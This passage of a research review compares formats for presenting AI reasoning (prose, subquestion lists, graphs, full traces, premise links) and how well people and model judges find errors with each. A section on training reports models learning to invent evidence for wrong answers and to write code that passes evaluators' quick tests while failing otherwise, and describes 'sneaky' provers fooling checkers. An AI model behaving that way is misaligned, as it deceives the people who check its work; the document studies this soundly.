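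The choice of planted errors also limits both experiments. Lim and colleagues used two kinds, a wrong calculation and a premise that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. A reader can find either by redoing one line or comparing two. Lim and colleagues did not test a missing subquestion, the mistake that is hardest to notice in a list, as in version B. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps but did not use a list of subquestions.

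Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 argue for a wrong answer and let it choose how, which is closer to how a model misleads people. In a separate check of 60 such arguments, two coders found that 50% drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out an important constraint. An argument could have more than one fault. Localization is harder to score with this method because no single step is wrong by design.

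For someone choosing a display now, the evidence favours adding a summary of the given quantities and links between steps for short calculations, and an argument map for hard word puzzles. It gives no reason to expect that having a model write subquestions instead of prose will by itself expose more errors. Xie and colleagues found that subquestions with answers helped people notice wrong answers, but they compared this format with an answer alone, not with a prose explanation.

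### The formats people prefer

After their experiment, Lim and colleagues asked the 50 students which format was most helpful for evaluating AI answers. Plan-and-solve got 13 votes, plain chains of thought and lists of subquestions got 11 each, and the template got seven. The researchers conclude that people prefer planned or decomposed reasoning, and those two formats did get 24 votes together. But plan-and-solve led plain chains of thought by only two votes, and lists of subquestions tied with them, so the vote is no evidence that students preferred either format to plain chains of thought.

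The answers to more specific questions were mixed:

| Which format ... | Plain chain of thought | Plan-and-solve | List of subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| made it easiest to detect incorrect steps? | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong? | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| made you most confident in deciding whether to trust it? | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| helped you evaluate the solution critically? | 6 | 10 | 16 |

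Students most often chose the list of subquestions as the best format for seeing where reasoning goes wrong, and they located errors with it in 19 of 21 cases. Lim and colleagues say it was also the format in which students most often saw mistakes that weren't there, but that ranking rests on the difference between five false alarms and two. The case against plan-and-solve is stronger, because it got the most votes overall and the most for confidence, yet students who named a faulty step in it were wrong in 9 of 21 cases.

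Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap. Students with the graph were the most satisfied and also found the most errors, while students with plain text gave the lowest ratings for overall satisfaction and for wanting to use the format again. But pseudo-code got the highest ratings for engagement, and stepped text got the highest for wanting to study mathematics with the format. Each student rated only one display, so the ratings don't show which display students would choose after trying all four. Some ratings are also hard to interpret. For example, 57% of the students with pseudo-code gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, although Zhou and colleagues describe pseudo-code as the only interactive display without that feature.

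Wang and colleagues found the clearest gap between how much a format helped people and how they rated it. On word puzzles, the graph helped people reject wrong answers, but they rated it 0.76 points lower for satisfaction and 0.72 points lower for usability, on a seven-point scale, than others rated the text. On visual puzzles, the graph made people's decisions worse, but they rated it 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.68 points higher for helpfulness. People found the graph more demanding than the text on both kinds of puzzle.

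People can dislike using a display because it exposes the AI's mistakes. One participant with word puzzles wrote that once the AI "gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and stopped trusting it. Among graph users, 22.8% of those with word puzzles tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 5.9% of those with visual puzzles. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would choose text for the word puzzles and the graph for the visual ones, which is the worse display in each case.

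## Why a display can raise confidence without improving judgment

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI answer shown alone with one shown with either a summary of the AI's reasoning or the full reasoning text. The experiment was larger than Wang and colleagues' and found a similar gap between how people feel about written reasoning and how well they do with it.

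### Bare answers, summaries and full traces

The 559 participants, recruited online in the United States, each worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. They had to send a chatbot at least one message per problem. The answer-only and summary groups used GPT-5. Its full reasoning isn't available to users, so the third group used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose full reasoning is. That group saw the reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that both models scored five out of ten.

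| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries raised trust slightly (p = 0.011) and made the chatbot more enjoyable, but they didn't improve scores. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of a summary from 0.37 fewer problems solved to 0.23 more, so any benefit was small at most. The comparison is clean because both groups used the same model.

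People with full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people with bare answers. The cause is less clear, because gpt-oss-20b's arguments may differ from GPT-5's even when the two models score the same, and only the full-trace group had the button. The scores also combine problems the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they don't show whether full traces led people to accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones.

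All three groups overestimated their scores. The gap was widest with full traces (2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for bare answers). People in that group scored lower without noticing, and their estimates were no higher than the other groups'. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the overestimation the AI caused. People's confidence in single answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. On a 100-point scale, they were only about 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the groups did not differ significantly.

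### Easy reading and the look of an explanation

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in a text. People can mistake that ease for a sign that the text is true or that they have understood it.

Fernandes and colleagues think fluency explains their results. Participants who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, even after the analysis allowed for differences in trust. This evidence is indirect. Participants rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the session more. Interest is also not the same as ease of reading, and summaries did not significantly increase overestimation. As a follow-up, the researchers suggest a direct test that varies how fluent an explanation is while keeping its length the same.

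A reader may also take the mere presence of reasoning as a sign of care. The experiment with links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* shows this well, because Kim and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were and how well the AI had justified its answer.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1 to 7) |
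|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without links, participants rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost the same, at 5.51 and 5.52. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, but they also made people more confident after a wrong answer. A display can therefore help people reject mistakes and still make those who miss them more confident.

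The wrong answers to these hard questions were unusually tempting, and people who saw only the answer accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. The high acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions, but the comparison between displays is still fair.

### Staying close to the stated answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. An evaluator who first reads that 4,320 passengers travel on a weekday may look for a calculation that gives that total, such as 12 × 9 × 40. If she had worked out the total herself, she might have asked which buses run on a weekday.

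*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed more detected fewer errors. This is consistent with anchoring, but people may instead have agreed with the conclusion because they overlooked the errors.

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments, a wrong verdict clearly lowered accuracy only when people saw it with the reasoning or a confidence score. People may be more likely to accept an answer when something shown beside it appears to justify it.

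### When checking is worth the effort

These accounts make over-reliance sound like a flaw in how people think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. The researchers describe this trade-off in words, but a simple formula shows how it works:

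value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of missing it

Suppose an evaluator thinks that one answer in ten is wrong, that a check would find 80% of errors, and that a missed error would waste an hour of her time. She would then expect a check to save her 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, before subtracting the time it takes. If she reads a polished explanation and comes to believe that only one answer in fifty is wrong, the expected saving falls to just under a minute. She will now skip a two-minute check, even though the answers are no more reliable than before. Fluent writing, or just the presence of reasoning, could cause over-reliance by making a check seem less necessary.

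A display can also make an AI's answer easier to check, which is the main argument for explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

- **Harder mazes.** On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 there was no clear difference, although the researchers had predicted one for the middle size.
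- **Harder explanations.** Some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right ..."). They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** In one version the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each.
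- **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The written directions were a form of explanation, but people who saw them were no more inclined to accept the AI's suggestion. This also counts against the idea that any explanation raises trust. However, the researchers had designed the task to limit the role of trust, so explanations may still raise trust in a friendly chatbot.

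Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted and found that people rely on the AI more when its explanation is harder to follow. Fernandes and colleagues mistakenly cite this work as predicting that effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, and present their full-trace result as evidence against it. But Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict poor performance with long reasoning texts. One participant in the full-trace group complained that the responses were "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time.

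*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides further evidence in favor of explanations. In its experiments, which included correcting spelling and grammar, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations.

Mazes are an especially favourable case, though, because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made every wrong suggestion visibly break a rule. Reasoning in words can be wrong without any such sign. Making the rows of version B easier to read, for example, would not reveal the missing question about weekend buses. Lim and colleagues also use the cost-benefit account to argue that a clear structure keeps the effort of checking manageable, but the structure can only help with faults that readers could find by following it.

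### Training for approval and training for checking

Developers can make a model more persuasive without meaning to. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training with human feedback raised people's overall approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, but the answers became hardly any more correct.

Wen and colleagues also found that when the trained models defended wrong answers about a long passage, they selected favourable evidence or made it up. Their arguments were consistent but untrue, or contained subtle errors about cause and effect. After training, the models also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

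The programs are a reason for caution about checkable formats. Evaluators could run them, and in a pilot study people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this light testing by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs. Training a model on quick judgments of subquestion trees might similarly produce trees in which every row passes a spot check even when the answer is wrong. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment judged such trees.

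Researchers have also tried training models to be easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this by repeating three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" model learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

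The verifier became harder to fool during training. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful model's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky model's. The same procedure can therefore produce text that helps or deceives a checker, depending on which model the developer releases.

This kind of training can make a model less accurate, because it has to solve the problem and satisfy the verifier at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the first model's solution so that it is easier to check. In theory, the translator's best strategy is to be faithful to the original, so it shouldn't hide mistakes. The researchers report clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leave tests with human readers to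 future work.

None of these experiments compared prose with subquestions, evidence or expandable views. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in written arguments and in code, which suggests that it isn't specific to prose. The translator experiment comes closest to testing format, since the translator changes the presentation but not the solution. However, it had no human readers, so it can't show that a new presentation helps anyone find errors.

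### Which remedies work

Designers have tried to make people think before they agree with an AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. With these measures, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so some of the effect may have come from general suspicion. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

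Asking people to commit to their own answer first should weaken anchoring. Fernandes and colleagues recommend similar steps, such as asking "What do you think?" while the model is working, but did not test them. When participants in their study described how they had used the chatbot, only 20.8% of those with full traces and 28.6% of those with summaries reported comparing its reasoning with their own answer. Wang and colleagues made everyone answer first and still found that many people followed wrong reasoning. They had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped.

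The evidence for hiding the conclusion is mixed. The button in the full-trace group was meant to encourage people to reason for themselves before seeing the answer, but this group did worst. Because the model also differed, we can't tell whether the button helped or hurt, and participants hardly mentioned it. Google DeepMind's evidence-only display also withheld the verdict, and it improved accuracy among newcomers, so what people see in place of the conclusion probably matters.

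Another approach is to show arguments against the answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on science and mathematics problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. Each group had 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

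| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.19 |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 |

People who saw both sides flagged the most wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong, but the full trace did just as well by d′. The main difference was that people with the trace were more willing to accept answers. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the difference between 53% and 47% could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but in their results that share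 was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. Two-sided arguments also helped little in the Google DeepMind experiments.

Pointing out contradictions has more direct support. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* happened to contradict themselves. In one, the answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was "yes", but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

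The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Most people accepted the wrong answer even though the contradictions gave them the facts needed to reach the right one. Highlighting the conflict might help more, as the blue route did in the maze. An automatic highlighter would have to raise far fewer false alarms than ReasonDiag. It would also need to compare the reasoning with the source, because the three rows of version B don't contradict one another.

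## When the evaluator is another model

An automatic highlighter would itself be an evaluator, and models already do much of the checking of AI output. Pandit and colleagues point out that experts cannot audit every solution a model writes during training. Model judges are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. Models also read other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring works less well on GPT-6 Astra, released that September, than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

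Reasoning also has to be presented in some format when the evaluator is a model. Developers can control exactly what the model sees when it judges each step, which is harder with a person who has the whole page in front of her.

### From whole solutions to single steps

A model can check a solution in three ways:

1. It reads the whole solution and decides whether there is a mistake anywhere.
2. It judges one step at a time, with the problem and all the earlier steps in view.
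3. It judges one step at a time and sees only the premises, meaning the facts and earlier steps on which that step depends.

In version A of the bus sum, the third method would show the model "81 trips", "40 passengers a trip" and the conclusion "3,420 passengers", but not the size of the fleet.

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all three with GPT-3.5. For the step-by-step checks, the model had to number the facts in the question, then label each step of its solution with the numbers of the facts and steps it used. A solution passed only if every step passed. The researchers used 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions for each of six tasks, mostly arithmetic. In the table, d′ is calculated from the average rates.

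| What the model checked | Worked examples in the prompt | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 2 | 97% | 7% | 0.41 |
| Each step, with all earlier text | 1 | 66% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Each step, with its premises only | 1 | 85% | 54% | 1.14 |
| Each step, with its premises only | None | 75% | 31% | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every solution when it read them whole. When it checked each step with all the earlier text included, it rejected far more flawed solutions but also a third of the valid ones, so it was no better at distinguishing valid solutions from flawed ones. Removing the irrelevant text improved its ability to do so, but only when the prompt included a worked example of a check. The first row comes from ordinary prose solutions and the others from solutions in the special format, so only the last three rows are directly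 comparable.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The experiment matters because later methods build on the same idea.

### Linking each step to its premises

Ling and colleagues' method works only if the model writes its solution in the required format. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary step-by-step prose and add the links between steps afterwards. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it.

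A model finds a step's premises by reading the solution up to that step and listing the earlier steps that the step relies on. Three of the larger models tested found 89% to 98% of the premises, depending on the model and the problems. Missing a premise is worse than listing an extra one, because a sound step can look unsupported when a premise is missing. The researchers also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, but this took many more questions, and the models often listed steps that mattered only indirectly.

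The check itself has three parts:

1. A model looks at the step alone for mathematical errors.
2. It decides whether the step is logically consistent with its premises.
3. A simple program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an "accumulation error".

In version B's prose, the sentence that arrives at 108 trips makes its own mistake. The last sentence correctly multiplies by 40 but starts from the incorrect figure of 108, so it is an accumulation error. Under Hard2Verify's rule, both sentences would count as wrong.

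Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on four collections of mathematics problems. They summarise the improvement in accuracy as 6 to 16 percentage points, but their full results range from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 17.5. The smallest Llama model lost accuracy on competition problems, and the other 27 comparisons all showed gains. The next table breaks down the results for two models on flawed solutions to grade-school problems.

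| Share of steps labelled correctly | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier text | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Steps wrong in themselves | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation errors | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Much of the improvement is in detecting accumulation errors, which the program finds by following links. The models that saw all the earlier text had to recognise this category themselves, and got no credit if they only called such a step wrong. The middle row is the most relevant to finding the first wrong step, and it shows gains of 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. Even these gains may not come entirely from hiding irrelevant text, because the premise method also uses separate prompts for mathematics and logic.

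Premise links also caused more false alarms. On competition problems where the final answer was right, GPT-4o's accuracy per step fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 70B's from 96.2% to 77.9%. If all of GPT-4o's mistakes were independent false alarms, the chance of at least one in a ten-step solution would rise from 13% to 57%.

The labels, which another model, o1-preview, wrote, also have weaknesses. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with its error labels in five. Some of the flawed solutions contained planted errors, which were easier to identify. With premises only, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in those with natural errors.

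Newer methods apply the idea to longer arguments. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. A model then checks each module separately. If a module relies on others, the checker gets their conclusions but not their proofs. In one olympiad proof, an earlier module had shown that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later module treated this as proof of a much stronger claim, that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. With the earlier conclusion stated separately, the checker caught the difference.

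With GPT-5.4 mini as the checker, the modular method found about 90% of the wrong steps in olympiad-level proofs. The same model reading the whole proof did about as well but raised more false alarms. On research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found clearly more errors than reading the whole paper at once. Splitting may help current models most with long texts, where a single check has to cover more.

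*VeryTrace* (2026) also sorts steps by type, so that ordinary code can check calculations. That would reliably catch version A's faulty multiplication, but not version B's mistake.

### How well models find the first wrong step

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify, their collection of AI solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. They scored models by balanced F1:

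balanced F1 = 2 × *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is accuracy on correct solutions and *b* is accuracy on flawed ones, where the model must also identify the first wrong step. A model that accepts every solution scores zero. The researchers asked models for the first wrong step directly. They also had models label every step, then took the first one marked wrong.

| Model | Asked for the first wrong step | Asked to label every step |
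|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Labelling every step helped 12 of the 23 models in this comparison and hurt 11. The strongest models tended to benefit. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling forces a model to inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps well.

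Success on easier problems did not carry over to these. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, and a specialised checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The weaker models failed mostly by accepting almost everything. In examples from Seed-OSS-36B, Pandit and colleagues found that the model accepted claims with only partial support. In one solution, the writer proved an equality for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and in another, the writer left out a case. Both gaps resemble the missing question in version B.

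More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score on labelling every step from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts hardly improved on a single attempt, so repeating a quick check is a poor substitute for checking carefully once.

Pandit and colleagues also report that three leading models were better at checking their own steps than at writing correct ones. They measured checking by the share of steps on which the model agreed with human experts. A model that accepts all its own steps gets the same score for checking as for solving, so a model only has to do better than that to count as better at checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, so a developer has reason to use a different model as the checker.

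*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests newer models on 888 university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but it both rejected the proof and matched the experts' account of the error for only 55.1% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 by this stricter standard, at 65.1. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 69.7 on Hard2Verify, because the proofs and scoring differ. The researchers also kept proofs on which another model's verdicts had varied, so these were unusually hard to judge.

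Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest balanced F1 for verdicts alone because it rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs. But it accepted 96.4% of the valid ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.49, compared with 1.43 for GPT-5.5. Opus could tell valid and invalid proofs apart about as well as GPT-5.5, but was less likely to reject a proof. A developer may be able to correct this without a better model, for example by accepting a proof only if it passes several independent checks, although this also rejects more valid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* uses this method, with eight checks by a specially trained model.

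### When splitting loses something

A premise-only check can miss a mistake in how a model understood the question, as one of Ling and colleagues' examples shows. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies. The question is how many pennies she has now, and the correct answer is 63. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into pennies and calculated that she started with 267. The check passed this step because it follows from the numbers the model cited.

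Splitting also fails when a step depends on almost everything before it. In one of Ling and colleagues' tasks, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, with each step building on all the earlier ones. On this task, the premise-only check caught only 6% of flawed solutions. *Graph of Verification* (2025) addresses this by letting the checker judge several steps as one block and see more than the direct premises.

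Similar problems arise when an automated fact-checker splits a sentence into smaller claims. It might turn "Each bus in service makes 9 trips a day" into "Each bus makes 9 trips a day", which is false on weekdays although the original is true. The fact-checker might also make "3 of them run only at weekends" a separate claim without stating what "them" refers to.

How often this happens depends on the system. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, inspected 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three did not split the text completely, two left a reference unclear and one produced an uninformative claim. None left anything out. Correcting them changed the final scores very little, so a competent splitter's errors need not affect the results much.

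Tests of whether splitting claims makes fact-checking more accurate have had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and inconsistent changes for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with claims about numbers, especially those that were partly right, because it led to better searches for evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) got better results from a model trained to split claims than from prompting alone, and suggests that splitting claims too finely adds noise.

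In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the disagreement. They split 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators gave a verdict on each subclaim and marked the sentences that supported the verdict. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours. F1 here combines how many of the true and false rumours the model identified with how often it was right when it called a rumour true or false.

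| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

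Splitting clearly helped when each subclaim came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but annotators had then already done much of the work. When all the evidence was repeated for each subclaim, splitting brought no significant gain even with human verdicts, and the score fell sharply with the model's own verdicts. The figures in the last two rows are less precise because they varied more between runs. On a larger fact-checking collection, where the model had neither verdicts nor separate evidence for the subclaims, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

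The kind of mistake in the subclaim verdicts also matters. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's verdicts with those of a smaller model that answered "unverified" more often. They argue that a missing verdict harms the final judgment less than a wrong one, although the smaller model also overlooked nearly all the false subclaims.

### Do these results carry over to people?

The tests of premise links and claim splitting measured only how well models check reasoning. We could use them to predict which display would help a person only if we knew that people and models find the same things hard.

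Some evidence suggests that the same things help models and people check reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a small model could check, and people also judged its correct solutions more accurately. Akhter and colleagues' model did no better with subclaims alone and improved only when it also had reliable verdicts. Xie and colleagues' participants similarly gained nothing from subquestions until they saw the answers. But those participants were looking for signs that a model was wrong, while Akhter and colleagues' model was judging rumours, so the similar results may be a coincidence.

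Other evidence suggests caution in applying results from model evaluators to people. Premise-only checks helped GPT-3.5 partly because it accepted almost every solution when it read the whole solution at once. The students in Lim and colleagues' experiment flagged nearly all the flawed solutions written in plain prose, although the problems were short.

Model judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three human annotators rate AI reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). These correlations are low partly because the annotators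 agreed so little that their average was too noisy for any judge to match closely.

In *EuroExec* (2026), which covers business decisions, a model judge's scores correlated strongly with human scores, but the judge rated the best systems too high and the worst too low. A designer who used such a judge to compare two displays might learn which one people would prefer but overestimate the difference.

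These last two studies compared quality ratings, and neither tested whether a format that helps a model find errors also helps a person. Akhter and colleagues suggest testing this for their own method, to see whether subclaims help journalists find missing evidence or just give them more to keep in mind.

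## How to run a comparison that could settle the question

Even a small difference in content can affect the result of a test with journalists or any other comparison of formats. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some of the models rejected far fewer correct recommendations when each review named the restaurant it described. If only one of two formats had included those names, the experimenters would have attributed the improvement to the format.

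### Build every display from one record

The safest way to keep the content the same is to store each solution once and generate all the displays from it:

1. Have a model solve the problem, and record for each step the question it answers, its answer, the earlier steps it uses and any source passage it relies on.
2. If the answer is meant to be wrong, put the error into the record and recalculate everything that depends on it.
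3. Produce each display from the record with a fixed template that keeps the wording of every step.
4. Compare the finished displays and remove anything that only one of them contains.

Inserting the error before making the displays ensures that they all contain the same mistake. It also makes it possible to use a model's own mistakes, which Lim and colleagues found hard to control across their separately written solutions.

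In the fourth step, the prose has to state in words ("these 81 trips") which steps of the reasoning belong together, because a tree shows this by position. The first screen of an expandable tree should show the top rows of the record rather than a newly written summary, which could contain a hint. The final answer should appear in the same place in every display. As a check, one colleague could try to rebuild the record from the prose and another from the fully opened tree. If their versions differ, one display probably contains something that the other lacks. Wang and colleagues had two coders inspect 180 of their argument maps, and the coders found no mismatch between the shortened labels and the full sentences.

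This procedure tests only layout. Factored decomposition would produce a different record, so experimenters who want to test it should keep the layout fixed and change how the model produces the reasoning.

### Choose errors that readers could plausibly meet

A comparison can use planted errors, whose locations are known, or a model's own mistakes, which are more realistic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used both to test reviewers of computer code. The bugs that paid programmers inserted were harder to find and more severe on average, but they weren't typical of a model. The others were mistakes by ChatGPT that a rater had already noticed, which is partly why they were easier to find.

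Experimenters can avoid that selection by choosing problems with known answers, keeping the model's solutions with wrong answers, and asking experts to find the first wrong step in each. The sample will then include mistakes that a casual reader would have missed.

A planted error also shouldn't look like an edit. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changes numbers only slightly, for example by swapping two digits. One type of error replaces the correct final value everywhere with the same wrong number, so the reasoning doesn't contradict itself. Another deletes the last quarter of the reasoning, which leaves a visible break. People who notice the break may reject the answer without understanding what is missing.

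The errors should include missing subquestions and faulty combinations as well as wrong calculations, because a format may expose one kind and hide another. The checkers' instructions also affect the results. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models acting as checkers caught 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% with one that listed kinds of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound solutions with either. With an instruction aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of sound solutions. The d′ values, which measure how well the checkers told flawed solutions from sound ones, are 0.35, 1.65 and 1.28 respectively. People may respond less strongly to instructions, but every group should still get the same ones.

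### Set the proportions, the baselines and the time

Half of the answers should be wrong, so that there are equal numbers of judgments for measuring sensitivity and false alarms. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, each student saw only one correct solution.

An experiment with half the answers wrong can compare formats, but it will probably overestimate how many errors people catch when a system is usually right. People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one study tested seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. Those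 bursts also increased false alarms. The best format should therefore get a second test with perhaps one wrong answer in ten.

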